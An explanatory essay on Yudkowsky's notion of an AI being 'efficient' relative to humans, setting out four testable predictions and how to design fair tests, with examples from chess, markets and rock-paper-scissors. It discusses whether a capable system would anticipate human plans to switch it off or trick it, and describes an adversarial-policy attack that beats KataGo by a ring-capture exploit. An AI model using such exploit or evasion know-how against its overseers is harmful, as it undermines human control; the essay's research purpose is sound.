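# Testable predictions from the claim that an AI is efficient relative to humans

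## What it means to call an AI efficient relative to humans

An AI is *efficient* relative to a person in some domain if it makes no errors there that the person can systematically predict. It may still make errors, even large ones, that the person cannot predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined the term on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of explanatory articles. He borrowed it from economics, where a market is efficient if its prices already reflect what traders know.

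Arguments about superhuman AI often rely on the idea that the AI is efficient relative to humans, often without naming it. If someone proposes a clever way to restrain a very capable system, others may reply that the system would foresee the plan, since even humans thought of it. If someone predicts that such a system will pursue its goal in some wasteful way, others may reply that it won't, because even humans can see the waste. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky defines the assumption behind these replies, treating a system's estimates separately from its choices.

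### Efficient estimates

Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. A system has it, relative to you, if you cannot predict the direction in which its estimates are wrong.

Yudkowsky's example is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms every human at intellectual work) may not know the exact number, but we should not expect in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high. Suppose we expected it to answer 1.1 × 10^57 and had good reason to think this was 10% too high. A system that reasons at least as well as we do could follow the same reasoning, divide by 1.1, and answer 10^57 instead. Its answer would probably still be somewhat wrong, but we could not predict whether it would be too high or too low.

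Efficiency is different from accuracy. An AI's estimates can be off by a factor of three, too high as often as too low, and still be efficient relative to humans if we don't know how to improve them. Estimates that are off by only 1% are inefficient if we know they are always too low.

As Yudkowsky states, the argument from the star requires that the system can always learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as any model a human or a human institution uses. If people could sometimes consider the true hypothesis when the system could not represent it, they would out-predict the system in those cases, however well it did in the rest.

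Yudkowsky's main comparison is with the efficient markets hypothesis, which he applies only to short-term prices in heavily traded markets. According to Yudkowsky, anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% changes a month ahead in the share prices of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, is mistaken. The market can still be wrong, and prices do sometimes correct sharply, but we don't find people who can reliably predict the corrections. So if a theory of the economy implies large predictable price movements, we infer that the theory is false. If somebody earns steady money by selling options (contracts that oblige the seller to pay out when a price moves far enough) and the method looks simple, we suspect that a rare loss will eventually wipe out the gains. Yudkowsky wants us to be at least as suspicious of a person who proposes to improve on an efficient AI's estimates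 as a believer in efficient markets is of an uncle who boasts of having foreseen the rise of General Motors.

A market can also be inefficient even though nobody can profit from its mistakes. Yudkowsky draws this distinction in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), in a passage that *What capitalism is good at* (2018) reproduces. He calls the market in Microsoft shares efficient because the price is neither too high nor too low relative to anything you can know about it. Some houses are overpriced, but you cannot make money from this because you cannot short-sell a house (sell a borrowed one now and buy it back later for less). He calls such a market inexploitable rather than efficient. So a failure to profit from a system's mistakes is weak evidence that nobody can foresee them.

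### Efficient choices

A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always achieves at least as much expected utility as the best strategy you can think of. Utility here measures how well an outcome satisfies the system's preferences, not yours, and expected utility is the average utility over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

The standard illustration is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Somebody argues that it would adopt strategy X, which yields M paperclips. We think of a strategy Y that yields N, and N is greater than M. We cannot conclude that the maximizer will adopt Y, because it may have found something better than either. According to Yudkowsky's Arbital article, we can strongly predict that it will not adopt X. If it does adopt X after all, then Y had a flaw that we missed,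 or X yields more than we thought. In practice, he suggests, we should usually skip the escape clauses and say flatly that the maximizer would not do X, because Y makes more paperclips. (The inference also takes for granted that we have the goal right, so a surprising choice could count against that assumption instead.)

To be efficient, the system must also be able to conceive of any useful strategy that people can, which means searching at least as wide a space of options. Yudkowsky recommends leaving psychology out altogether and imagining a time machine that always gives the output leading to the greatest number of future paperclips. Nobody would predict such a device's output from its habits.

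He finds no counterpart to instrumental efficiency in markets, because a price is an estimate and a market does not directly select among plans. Suppose someone spent a hundred million dollars to guarantee plenty of trading, and wanted the market itself to design a new type of nuclear plant that runs on liquid fluoride thorium. The market would be instrumentally efficient only if, whenever somebody announced before trading began that design X had an expected value of M, we would be confident that either the market's final design would be worth at least M or the claim about X was wrong. Nobody has worked out how to set up such a market.

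Corporations do choose between plans, but they are not efficient relative to humans either. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* allows that a large company can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could, but outsiders can often see a better strategy than the company's own. A company's share price may be efficient even when its management is not. Yudkowsky points to share prices that jump when a firm dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that many traders had long recognized as a mistake. The mistake went on for years because the traders could not profit by correcting it. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, can pool human knowledge about near-term questions, but no known method does the same for human strategic skill.

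Economics has a well-studied precedent for efficient estimates but none for efficient choices, so games are the obvious place to look for examples of instrumental efficiency.

### Efficient relative to whom?

Efficiency is a relation between a system, an observer and a domain, so a claim that an AI is efficient has no definite meaning unless it specifies all three.

Yudkowsky writes in the same Arbital article that an ordinary player should regard a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient relative to them. The program will make no mistake that the player can understand as a mistake. If it makes an unexpected move, the player should conclude that it is about to do exceptionally well or that the move they expected was surprisingly bad, not that the program likes to push pawns. The player cannot find a better path to the program's goal by studying the board.

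But he makes an exception for an International Grandmaster with hours to think. He judged that the programs of his day were not efficient relative to the best human analysts, although they played far better than any person alive. They were "not yet so advanced that every move that looks to us like a mistake" had to be secretly clever. When a strong player claims to have found a better move than the program's, we don't dismiss the claim out of hand, as we would a secret formula for predicting the stock market. The same program was therefore efficient relative to one observer but not another.

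Yudkowsky adds that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains, such as tic-tac-toe, in which perfect players exist. A commenter on the article considered Google Maps as another example but rejected it, guessing that when its suggested route looks stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it is.

Yudkowsky also uses "efficient" on its own to describe an AI that is epistemically and instrumentally efficient relative to all of humanity, across all domains. Such an AI is almost surely superintelligent. Arguments about future AI tend to use the word in this sense, which is a much stronger claim than saying that a chess program is efficient relative to a casual player.

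### The charge of untestability

One objection to the large claim is that nothing could count against it. Any plan to switch the system off, trick it, or play it off against a rival can be dismissed by saying that the system would have anticipated it. Thought experiments cannot provide counterevidence, because the assumption determines how they end, and critics cannot point to a real superintelligence that somebody outwitted, because none has existed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar charge against Yudkowsky's wider case that advanced AI would be catastrophic. A defender can reply that the assumption rules out certain observable events, such as a person correctly predicting a system's errors, and that we can look for those events now wherever machines already outperform people.

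Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the ends their designers intend), questioned how much efficiency matters in a comment under the Arbital article. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that relied on epistemic efficiency. Being efficient relative to someone means, roughly, being smarter than they are in every way, whereas the systems people usually discuss are smarter than humans in some ways. It seemed to him that little changes when a system goes from being smarter in some ways to being smarter in every way. The nature of the safety problem and the system's economic value stay the same, and the only difference is that humans find it harder to do anything useful. He concluded that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. He added that assuming efficiency, if anything, makes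 the safety problem easier, and that he was willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate as a first step.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this, writing that efficiency is very powerful and "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". He still defended the assumption because he thought it extremely plausible for a system with enough raw cognitive power, and because market prices and game-playing programs are understandable precedents. He also argued that efficiency separates superintelligences from weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to class with them. Above all, he saw it as a short reply to anyone who says that a highly capable AI will do something for a reason that a human could improve on.

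The two men disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes efficiency relative to human civilization as sufficient "(though not necessary)" for an AI to anticipate any tactic that a human has thought of. A system could anticipate most such tactics, including the one that matters, and still have blind spots. Many arguments need only the weaker premise that an AI that performs as well as exceptionally competent people will *probably* see a strategy that a person sees. A failed test of efficiency would therefore damage arguments that require an AI to anticipate every human tactic, but it would not damage those that require it to anticipate only most of them, or show that advanced AI is safe.

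### Average superiority

Much of the confusion about efficiency comes from mistaking it for *average superiority*, a more familiar idea. A system has average superiority over people if it does better than they do on typical cases. Chess ratings measure this, and so do most comparisons between a machine's error rate and a doctor's.

Common definitions of superhuman AI define it by its superiority to humans. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, calls a machine weakly superhuman if it is better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticizes the usual account of superintelligence, which requires a system to exceed human intelligence in practically all domains. A system could meet either definition whether or not people can predict its remaining errors.

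An AI can have average superiority over a person without being efficient relative to her. Suppose a program forecasts tomorrow's temperature in a hundred towns with an average error of two degrees, while a local forecaster's average error is four degrees. The forecaster has noticed that the program's forecasts for the ten coastal towns are always three degrees too low. She adds three degrees to those forecasts, keeps the rest, and now beats the program. A person can therefore disprove a claim of efficiency with one correction that works, even if she is worse than the program at the task.

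Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* treats superhuman and efficient as separate levels of ability. A *superhuman* program always wins, while an *efficient* one gains no marginal improvement from human advice. By the article's rough dating, computer chess was superhuman in 2006 and only "somewhere around" efficient in 2016. The 2016 date is marked as needing a citation, and it fits a little awkwardly with Yudkowsky's remark that an apparent blunder by a chess program might be a real one. The levels need not arrive in this order. In a rich domain, an AI could play well enough to shock human masters and still have strange weak spots, in which it makes moves that those masters can see are wrong. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a perfect program is efficient relative to any adult who knows the game, since nobody can improve on its moves, but it is not superior to such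 an adult, because every game between them is a draw.

Even careful people confuse the two ideas. In his reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky remarks that an AI that is not efficient at chess cannot even play superhuman chess. Read literally, this contradicts the article above it, in which programs far stronger than any human are still not efficient. The remark is true only if the observer is someone like the ordinary player.

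A reader's comment under the same Arbital article makes a subtler slip in offering a short proof that superintelligences are efficient at all tasks. The first premise is that an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew of. The second is that superintelligences are by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in their own predictions. The comment argues that if a human could predict one of these errors, the superintelligence could too and would already have corrected it, which is a contradiction.

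The proof's weak point is the word "better", which is ambiguous. If it means better in every instance, the second premise nearly assumes the proof's conclusion. If it means better on average, the proof fails, because a system can be far better than people at finding its own errors and still miss one that a person notices. Match results also show only average superiority. A program that wins a thousand games out of a thousand against the world's best players may still not be efficient, because its opponents were trying to win and may never have looked for the one type of position that it reliably misplays.

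## What the claim forbids

Efficiency leads to four predictions, so a test of it has to check more than whether the system wins. The system will do at least as well as people at the task (*outcome*). People will not be able to predict which way its estimates will be wrong (*no foreseeable error*), name a choice that serves the system's goal better than the one it made (*no better choice*), or find a strategy that repeatedly profits from a specific weakness (*no exploit*).

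We could observe a violation of any of these predictions. But each also allows events that look like failures, such as a lost game or a wildly wrong estimate, so those events don't refute the claim.

### Outcome

Suppose a chess program's task is to beat one particular woman. They alternate colours, and over many games she wins more often than it does. She can then name a better strategy for the program, which is to play exactly as she does, because two players with the same strategy break even on average. So the program is not efficient relative to her. This argument shows only that an efficient program does at least as well as she does, and in tic-tac-toe it could do no better if she played perfectly.

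In harder games we usually expect the stronger player to win, even if we can't guess its moves. Yudkowsky asked in 2008 what that expectation means. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is a weak player. To guess either player's next move, he can only look for the best move he can find himself, so his guesses for the two players are identical in every position. He still believes that Kasparov is better, but it isn't obvious how he could check this.

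He answers that the belief is about how the game ends. Someone who thinks Kasparov is the better player puts more probability on "Kasparov wins" than on a draw or a win for Mr. G, and the bigger the gap in skill, the higher that probability. "Kasparov wins" allows a vast number of final positions but rules out a vast number of others, so a game can contradict it.

The claim can forbid outcomes only by giving them low probabilities. Suppose Yudkowsky gives Kasparov an 80% chance of winning, a 15% chance of drawing and a 5% chance of losing. A sceptic thinks the players are equals and gives 30%, 40% and 30%. If Kasparov loses one game, that result is six times as likely on the sceptic's view. Yudkowsky should take notice, but he expected a loss in one game out of twenty anyway. If Kasparov loses three games in a row, the results are 216 times as likely on the sceptic's view.

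The same essay gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict whether he will turn left or right at the next junction. You need to know that he wants you to catch your flight, plans competently, and knows the city, but you don't need to know where the drive starts. Astronomers who want a precise model of the solar system, by contrast, have to start from the planets' current positions and calculate forward.

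A system doesn't need great intelligence to produce this pattern. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature next week without knowing when the heating will switch on. The prediction about Kasparov is more informative because Mr. G is trying to bring about a different result.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later replaced Kasparov with the chess program Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they played Stockfish, they could not predict its moves, but they could easily predict the winner. They expect that as AIs acting in the real world get smarter, their actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that they will achieve their goals. However, we know Stockfish's goal from the rules of chess. If we don't know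 an AI's goal, we have no definite outcome to check.

Even when the outcome prediction succeeds, it supports only average superiority. The other three predictions are harder to satisfy.

### No foreseeable error

This prediction restates the definition of epistemic efficiency. A person refutes it by announcing a correction to the AI's estimates before the answers are known, provided the corrected estimates then score better over a run of cases. The forecaster who adds three degrees for the coastal towns does this. Spotting an error afterwards or making one lucky correction doesn't refute the prediction.

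People can sometimes predict the direction of an error without being able to improve the estimate, so a critic has to offer a better number to refute the claim. Suppose an insurer's program estimates the average annual fire loss on a certain type of house. Each house has a one in a thousand chance each year of a fire that does $300,000 of damage, so the program estimates $300. Anyone can predict that this figure will be too high for the next house, and they will be right for 999 houses out of a thousand. But an insurer who charged less than $300 would lose money on average.

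The reader's comment under the Arbital article contains a short proof that superintelligences are efficient, which would make such tests unnecessary if it worked. The proof's first premise, that an AI corrects every bias it knows of, is plausible for a system that aims at accuracy and can revise its answers freely.

Real systems may fall short on both counts. A chess program with a minute left on its clock may have no time to recheck an evaluation that it has reason to doubt. A weather service might knowingly overstate the chance of rain because its customers would rather carry an umbrella for nothing than get wet. A person could foresee that error even though the service foresees it too. (A defender could reply that the service's private estimates are still efficient, and only its published ones are not.)

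The second premise, that the system predicts its remaining errors better than humans do, is not enough if "better" means better on average. Suppose a system is liable to make 1,000 different errors, and it foresees and corrects 990 of them. A person foresees only 50, but one of her 50 is among the ten that the system missed. The system foresees about twenty times as many errors as she does, but she can still refute the claim that it is efficient relative to her. For the proof to work, the system must foresee every error that she foresees.

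Limiting the premise to *remaining* errors closes the gap only by assuming what the argument set out to prove, that people can't foresee any of those errors. If the system has already corrected every error it foresaw, it foresaw none of the ones that remain, so people who do no better than the system can't foresee any of them either.

No program can foresee all its own errors in every possible setting. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence it cannot predict at all. One such sequence comes from running a copy of the predictor at each step and outputting the opposite of its prediction. Anyone who knows this method and can run a copy of the predictor can foresee every error it makes on that sequence. People working without machines usually can't run such a copy, so the theorem doesn't show that they could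 outguess a given AI. We have to test whether they can.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) clarifies the required standard. It proposes that you defer to an expert if, for every decision, you would rather use the expert's opinions than your own. It proves that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours by every reasonable measure. If you would rather trust yourself on even one bet, you don't fully defer, however much better the expert usually is.

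Such trust can be limited to certain questions. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whom you might trust completely about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. If an AI is efficient within a domain, it warrants this kind of limited trust. Their result also implies that someone who can improve on an expert's estimate can usually describe a decision in which relying on the expert would be a mistake.

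### No better choice

This prediction also restates a definition, in this case the definition of instrumental efficiency. You would refute it by naming a choice that serves the system's goal better than the one the system chose. The refutation holds only if the system had the same options and later play or analysis shows that your choice was better.

If an AI is efficient relative to humans, humans cannot predict its mistakes. A bad result alone does not disprove the claim. A poker player who folds a hand that would have won may still have been right to fold, given what she could see. Predictable moves do not disprove it either, because an efficient player makes the obvious move whenever that move is best. Even Yudkowsky can predict some things about Kasparov's play. He expects Kasparov to open by advancing his king's pawn rather than the pawn in front of his king's knight, and not to make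 a move that allows immediate checkmate.

If a player is better than you, you can't predict their every move, because you could then play just as well by making the moves you predicted. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who writes a superhuman chess program therefore gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

#### What a surprising move tells you

When a strong program makes a move that looks wrong to you, you should usually suspect that you have missed something, rather than that you have found a better move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains why, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated Kasparov. Deep Blue estimates its chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. Suppose you expected it to play X, but it plays Z, which you thought very unlikely. X being worse than you thought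 would explain why Deep Blue didn't play X, but not why it chose Z over all the other moves. It is more likely that Z is much better than you realized, so you should raise your estimate of Deep Blue's chance of winning.

The inference depends on how the player chooses its moves. Yudkowsky showed this in *Expected Creative Surprises* (24 October 2008), where he imagines assigning a probability to each move Kasparov might make in any position. He assumes that these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that Kasparov makes about one in ten of the moves given a 10% chance. (Calibration alone is easy. If there are 37 legal moves, you can give each a chance of 1 in 37.) A computer then plays by drawing its moves at random with these probabilities.

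On every turn, Yudkowsky makes the same forecast for the computer's move as he would for Kasparov's, yet he expects to beat the computer easily and lose badly to Kasparov. The computer's only knowledge of chess comes from Yudkowsky's guesses. It plays worse than he does because he would always choose the move that looks best to him, while the computer chooses that move only some of the time. If on each turn he gives a total probability of 5% to moves that are blunders, in case Kasparov sees something in them, the computer will get through forty moves without a blunder in only about 13% of its games.

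For example, you might think a queen sacrifice has a 5% chance of winning and a 95% chance of being a blunder. If you believe a strong player always makes the sacrifice when it wins, and makes it one time in a thousand when it is a blunder, you expect the strong player to make it about 5% of the time. If the strong player does make it, the chance that it wins rises to about 98%. The random player also makes the sacrifice about 5% of the time, but does so whether or not it wins, so seeing that player make it leaves the chance that it wins at 5%.

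The moves and the rules of chess completely settle the result, but nobody can work out all the consequences of the rules. Identical forecasts of the moves can therefore go with opposite forecasts of the result. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a stronger player as one who knows more of these consequences than you do, so a surprising move from such a player is evidence about a consequence you didn't know.

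A commenter on the 2008 essay objected that an opponent who picks legal moves at random is surprising too. You can't predict its moves, just as you can't predict a strong player's, but you are confident that you will win, and each strange move makes you more confident. So surprise alone is not evidence of skill. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that an AI could be hard to predict because it considers options that humans have trouble thinking about, and still be less competent than a human overall. We trust a strong player's strange moves because we have other evidence, usually a record of wins, that it chooses them well.

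This reasoning gives only a probability, so it doesn't justify a defender who calls every apparent blunder secretly brilliant. The probability depends heavily on how reliable the player is. If the strong player makes the losing sacrifice one time in twenty instead of one time in a thousand, seeing the sacrifice raises the chance that it wins to only about 51%. The inference is also weaker if the player was already losing, since it then had less to lose by gambling. If careful analysis confirms that the sacrifice loses and that your move would have won, you have found a better choice, however unlikely the program's reputation made that seem at first.

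### No exploit

Someone with an exploit can predict, before the game begins, that the system will go wrong in a certain type of position. If the system estimates its chances of winning there, she can also predict that the estimate will be too high. A single lucky win doesn't show that a player can predict these errors. Winning by being a better player in general doesn't show it either, though it would contradict the outcome prediction.

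A high average score does not rule out exploits, because results can show *non-transitivity*, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Suppose a player who always throws rock faces ten opponents, of whom eight always throw scissors, one always throws rock and one always throws paper. Each match has 1,000 throws, and a player's score is the number of throws won minus the number lost. The rock player scores +1,000 against each of the eight scissors players, 0 against the other rock player and −1,000 against the paper player, for an average of +700. Anyone who thinks of throwing paper will still beat this player every time.

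The same thing happens with more sophisticated players. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 43 programs that played one another in matches of 1,000 throws. The programs came from competitions in the early 2000s, and some were deliberately weak. One program, RussRocker4, predicts the next throw from patterns in earlier ones. It averaged about +172 points per match, the eighth-best result in the field, but lost to another program by about 530 points per match.

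Lanctot and colleagues measured this weakness by *exploitability*, which is how much a player loses to the best possible counter-strategy. Because that counter-strategy is hard to compute, they approximated exploitability in two ways. They first took each program's worst result against any other program in the field, which averaged a loss of 316 points. They then trained eight learning programs against each of the 43 programs and took the learning programs' best result, which raised the average loss to 420. Judging a player only against existing opponents can therefore make it look safer than it is.

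In rock-paper-scissors, unlike chess, an opponent who can predict your move can beat it. Lanctot and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the programs' throws, which random guessing would get right a third of the time. For the competition entries, the networks' accuracy ranged from 48% to 94%. The most predictable program, PeterBot, lost by 928 points to the opponent it did worst against.

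A player can avoid exploits and still play badly. RandBot throws at random, so no strategy can beat it on average, and its worst result in the field was a loss of about one point. But it also averaged about zero. Against RockBot, which always throws rock, RandBot keeps throwing at random, while even a child would switch to paper. RandBot therefore satisfies "no exploit" but violates "no better choice". The two aims are compatible. Greenberg, which won the second competition, had the highest average in the field, +288, and never lost to another program by more than about four points.

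A sufficiently strong system might have few exploits if games grow less like rock-paper-scissors as players improve. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest that they do in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They hypothesize that the strategies in a typical game form the shape of a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrow near perfect play. They found this shape in all nine games they studied. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in chess by counting the three-way cycles that pass through each strategy.

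The hypothesis supports the efficiency claim less than it might seem to, because it describes play that is close to perfect, and a program can be far better than every human and still be well short of that. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that people found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Very strong Go programs have also lost to opponents that are weak against everyone else.

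An exploit also refutes "no better choice" if the person can name the reply that the system should have made. In rock-paper-scissors this is easy, because anyone who beats rock with paper can see that scissors would have won. In a complicated game, someone might notice that a program loses whenever she uses an odd opening, but be unable to name a better reply.

She could tell the program to copy her, since her strategy would at least break even against itself. This is good advice if the program's only task is to beat her. But if her strategy loses to everyone else and the program has to play them too, copying her would make its results worse. To show that the program made a worse choice than a human could have made, she has to find a reply that improves its results against the opponents it faces.

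The table sets out the observation that would refute each prediction, and what each one allows.

| Prediction | What would refute it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Over many trials, people score higher than the system at the same task | Single losses; draws in games that people already play perfectly |
| No foreseeable error | People announce a correction in advance, and it improves the system's estimates over a run of cases | Large errors; errors that people notice only afterwards; errors in a predictable direction that nobody can reduce |
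| No better choice | A person names an option the system had, and play or analysis shows that it served the system's goal better | Obvious moves that anyone can guess; good choices that turn out badly; moves that only look like mistakes |
| No exploit | A person repeatedly gains from a specific weakness without being better at the task in general | A lucky win; a trick that works once and then fails |

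## Fixing the terms of a test in advance

Even people who agree on what would refute a prediction can disagree about whether it has happened. If a woman beats a Go program fourteen times out of fifteen, a defender of the efficiency claim can reply that her positions were very unusual, that she practised on a copy of the program, that the program was playing for something other than a win, or that somebody was bound to get lucky. Any of these replies might be right, but we can judge them fairly only if the tester wrote down the terms of the test before seeing the results.

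Researchers often settle such terms too late. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of research on one recent class of AI models, covers 27 papers that evaluate a model. In at least seven, the researchers chose a design, metric or threshold after evaluation had begun. One team redesigned its inputs several times, and a correlation score on a video-quality task rose from 0.576 to 0.797. In three papers, the researchers added comparison systems after seeing results. These choices may be honest, but they make it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the model rather than from the choices.

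### The domain

Most of the choices a tester faces came up in one well-documented attack on a Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an *adversarial policy*, a player meant only to beat one particular system, against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary, which loses to amateurs, gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits* (positions examined before each move), a setting at which they estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human.

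Whether KataGo failed within its domain depends on where the tester drew the boundary. Someone who uses KataGo to analyse professional games could sensibly define the domain as the positions that typically arise between strong players, which arguably excludes the ring positions. If the program has opponents, it is better to include every position the rules allow, because an opponent can steer the game towards whatever positions she likes.

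Testing in a small domain can also miss a weakness. The adversary sets up its ring, and wins, only on boards of at least 12 × 12 points. A tester who used only the 9 × 9 board would not have found this weakness in the full 19 × 19 game.

The boundary should describe the cases themselves, so that anyone can tell whether a new case lies inside it before knowing how the system did. An example is "Go on a 19 × 19 board under these scoring rules." If the boundary is "normal positions" and nobody has defined normal, a defender of the claim could call any position abnormal once the program had misplayed it.

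### The people

"Humans" could mean one named expert, the best team money can hire, or all of humanity. Testing one expert is inexpensive and the result is easy to interpret, but if she finds no error, we learn little about whether anyone else would. A well-paid team with months to prepare comes closer to the situation described in arguments about advanced AI, where many capable people would be looking for a flaw.

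The claim about all of humanity is the easiest to refute, because one person who reliably finds errors is enough. It is also the hardest to support. If only one person in a million could find a certain flaw, a test with a hundred people picked at random would miss it 99.99% of the time. Picking experts should improve the odds, but not necessarily by much. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weakness in all that time. Those players weren't looking for exploits, so their failure to find one was weak evidence that none existed.

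Testers are often vague about which people they compare an AI with. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that claims of "super-human" performance often rest on human comparisons that are neither rigorous nor well documented. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, the resources they had, how the testers recruited them, and how the human test differed from the AI's. All of these matter when testing efficiency too, and a tester can settle nearly all of them in advance.

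### The tools

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* says that we can no longer detect a chess program's departures from winning play "personally and without machine assistance". That wording suggests testing unaided people, which is simple and measures human insight directly. But people dealing with a very capable AI would have computers, and probably other AIs, so a claim about unaided people might not be the one that matters.

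If a test allows computers, someone could run KataGo with ten times the usual search, relay its moves, and beat ordinary KataGo without understanding anything about its errors. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by counting the computing power their adversary used, which was about 14% of what KataGo's training had taken. They also checked that the adversary was weak in general. It loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

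A copy of the system is an especially powerful tool. Wang and colleagues could feed any position to KataGo's neural network and see its output, though they could not read the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy has this much access. Attackers who can also read a model's internals have a further advantage, which matters most in image recognition. A tester who wants to know whether people could beat a program they can download should allow a copy. If the program runs only on its owner's computers, and the owner limits how often anyone can use it, she probably shouldn't.

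The terms should also separate finding an exploit from using one. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the exploit by studying the adversary's games, then beat several top programs without a computer's help. His wins show that an unaided person can use the exploit, but not that an unaided person could have found it, because a machine found it first. Someone who claims only that KataGo has no weakness that people can discover by themselves could accept Pelrine's wins without giving up the claim.

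### What each side knows

Economists who test whether a market is efficient have to decide what information its prices are supposed to reflect. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, sorted tests of the stock market by this *information set*. Weak-form tests check whether anyone can beat the market using only past prices. Semi-strong tests add other public information, such as company earnings. Strong-form tests add information that only some people have.

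The sorting lets a tester identify the level at which efficiency fails. Fama found no important evidence against efficiency at the first two levels and limited evidence against it at the third, where company insiders could profit from what they knew. The third result is unsurprising, because prices are unlikely to reflect information that only insiders have.

We can sort tests of an AI in much the same way. At the lowest level, a person sees only the system's past estimates and how they turned out, which is all the forecaster needed to correct a program's coastal temperature forecasts. At the next level, the person may use anything the system could also have used. At the top level, the person knows something the system was never told, as a doctor might after talking to a patient. If the person beats the system only at the top level, the system may have reasoned well from less information.

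In Go, both players see the whole board, so neither has private information about the position. But Pelrine knew a great deal about KataGo's habits, and KataGo had no information about Pelrine. A test of the "no exploit" prediction probably has to allow this imbalance, even if a defender of the claim might call it unfair, because an exploit is knowledge of the system's habits. The tester could also give the program the challenger's past games, if the program can use them.

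### What the system is trying to achieve

Even with the information settled, Fama could not yet test the market. He pointed out that the idea that prices "fully reflect" available information is too general to have testable consequences. Investors expect some return for holding shares, and they may demand more for holding riskier ones. So a test has to look for returns above the normal level:

z = r − E(r | Φ)

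Here r is a share's actual return, Φ is the information set, and E(r | Φ) is the return that investors should expect given that information. If the market is efficient, z averages zero, and no trading rule based on Φ can raise that average above zero. Nobody observes E(r | Φ), so the tester has to calculate it from a theory of how investors price risk.

Suppose the shares of small companies earn 12% a year, but a theory of normal returns predicts 10%. The market may be underpricing the shares, or they may be riskier than the theory assumes, in which case 12% is normal and the market has priced them correctly. In *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, Fama (1991) calls this the *joint-hypothesis problem*. Every test of efficiency also tests a theory of normal returns, so when the test fails, we don't know whether the market is inefficient or the theory is wrong.

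Fama's review gives a good example. In 1974 Jaffe reported that outsiders could profit by copying company insiders' trades, even up to eight months after those trades became public. This looked like a startling failure of market efficiency, but Seyhun later argued that the fault was in Jaffe's theory of normal returns. Insiders do relatively more of their buying in small companies, and small companies' shares earn more than Jaffe's theory predicted whether or not insiders buy them.

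Tests of an AI's choices face the same problem, with the system's goal in place of normal returns. An apparent mistake may mean that the system chose badly or that we misunderstood its goal. When a navigation app sends you along a slow road, it may have missed the fast one, or it may be saving fuel, avoiding tolls or keeping traffic away from a school. The commenter on Arbital who considered Google Maps as an example of an efficient system doubted that any reasonable definition of the app's goals would make its current routes the best possible.

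If a defender of the efficiency claim may choose the system's goal after seeing what it did, no choice can count as a mistake. She can always propose a goal that the system's choice served best, if necessary the goal of doing exactly what it did.

Games with fixed rules mostly avoid the problem, because the rules define what counts as winning. Go gives no reward for winning by a larger margin, so a program that gives up ten points and still wins has not made a mistake, though a casual observer might think it had. The tester should still check the program's settings, since a chess program may lose because its makers weakened it for beginners.

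Finance also has clean cases. When one company announces a bid for another, the target's share price rises by more than 15% on average over the three days around the announcement. A normal return is about 0.04% a day. Theories of normal returns may disagree about that 0.04%, but a 15% rise isn't normal under any of them. According to Fama, studies of such events therefore give the cleanest evidence about efficiency, and most of it supports efficiency. When prices respond slowly, over months, small differences between estimates of the normal return add up and the joint-hypothesis problem comes back.

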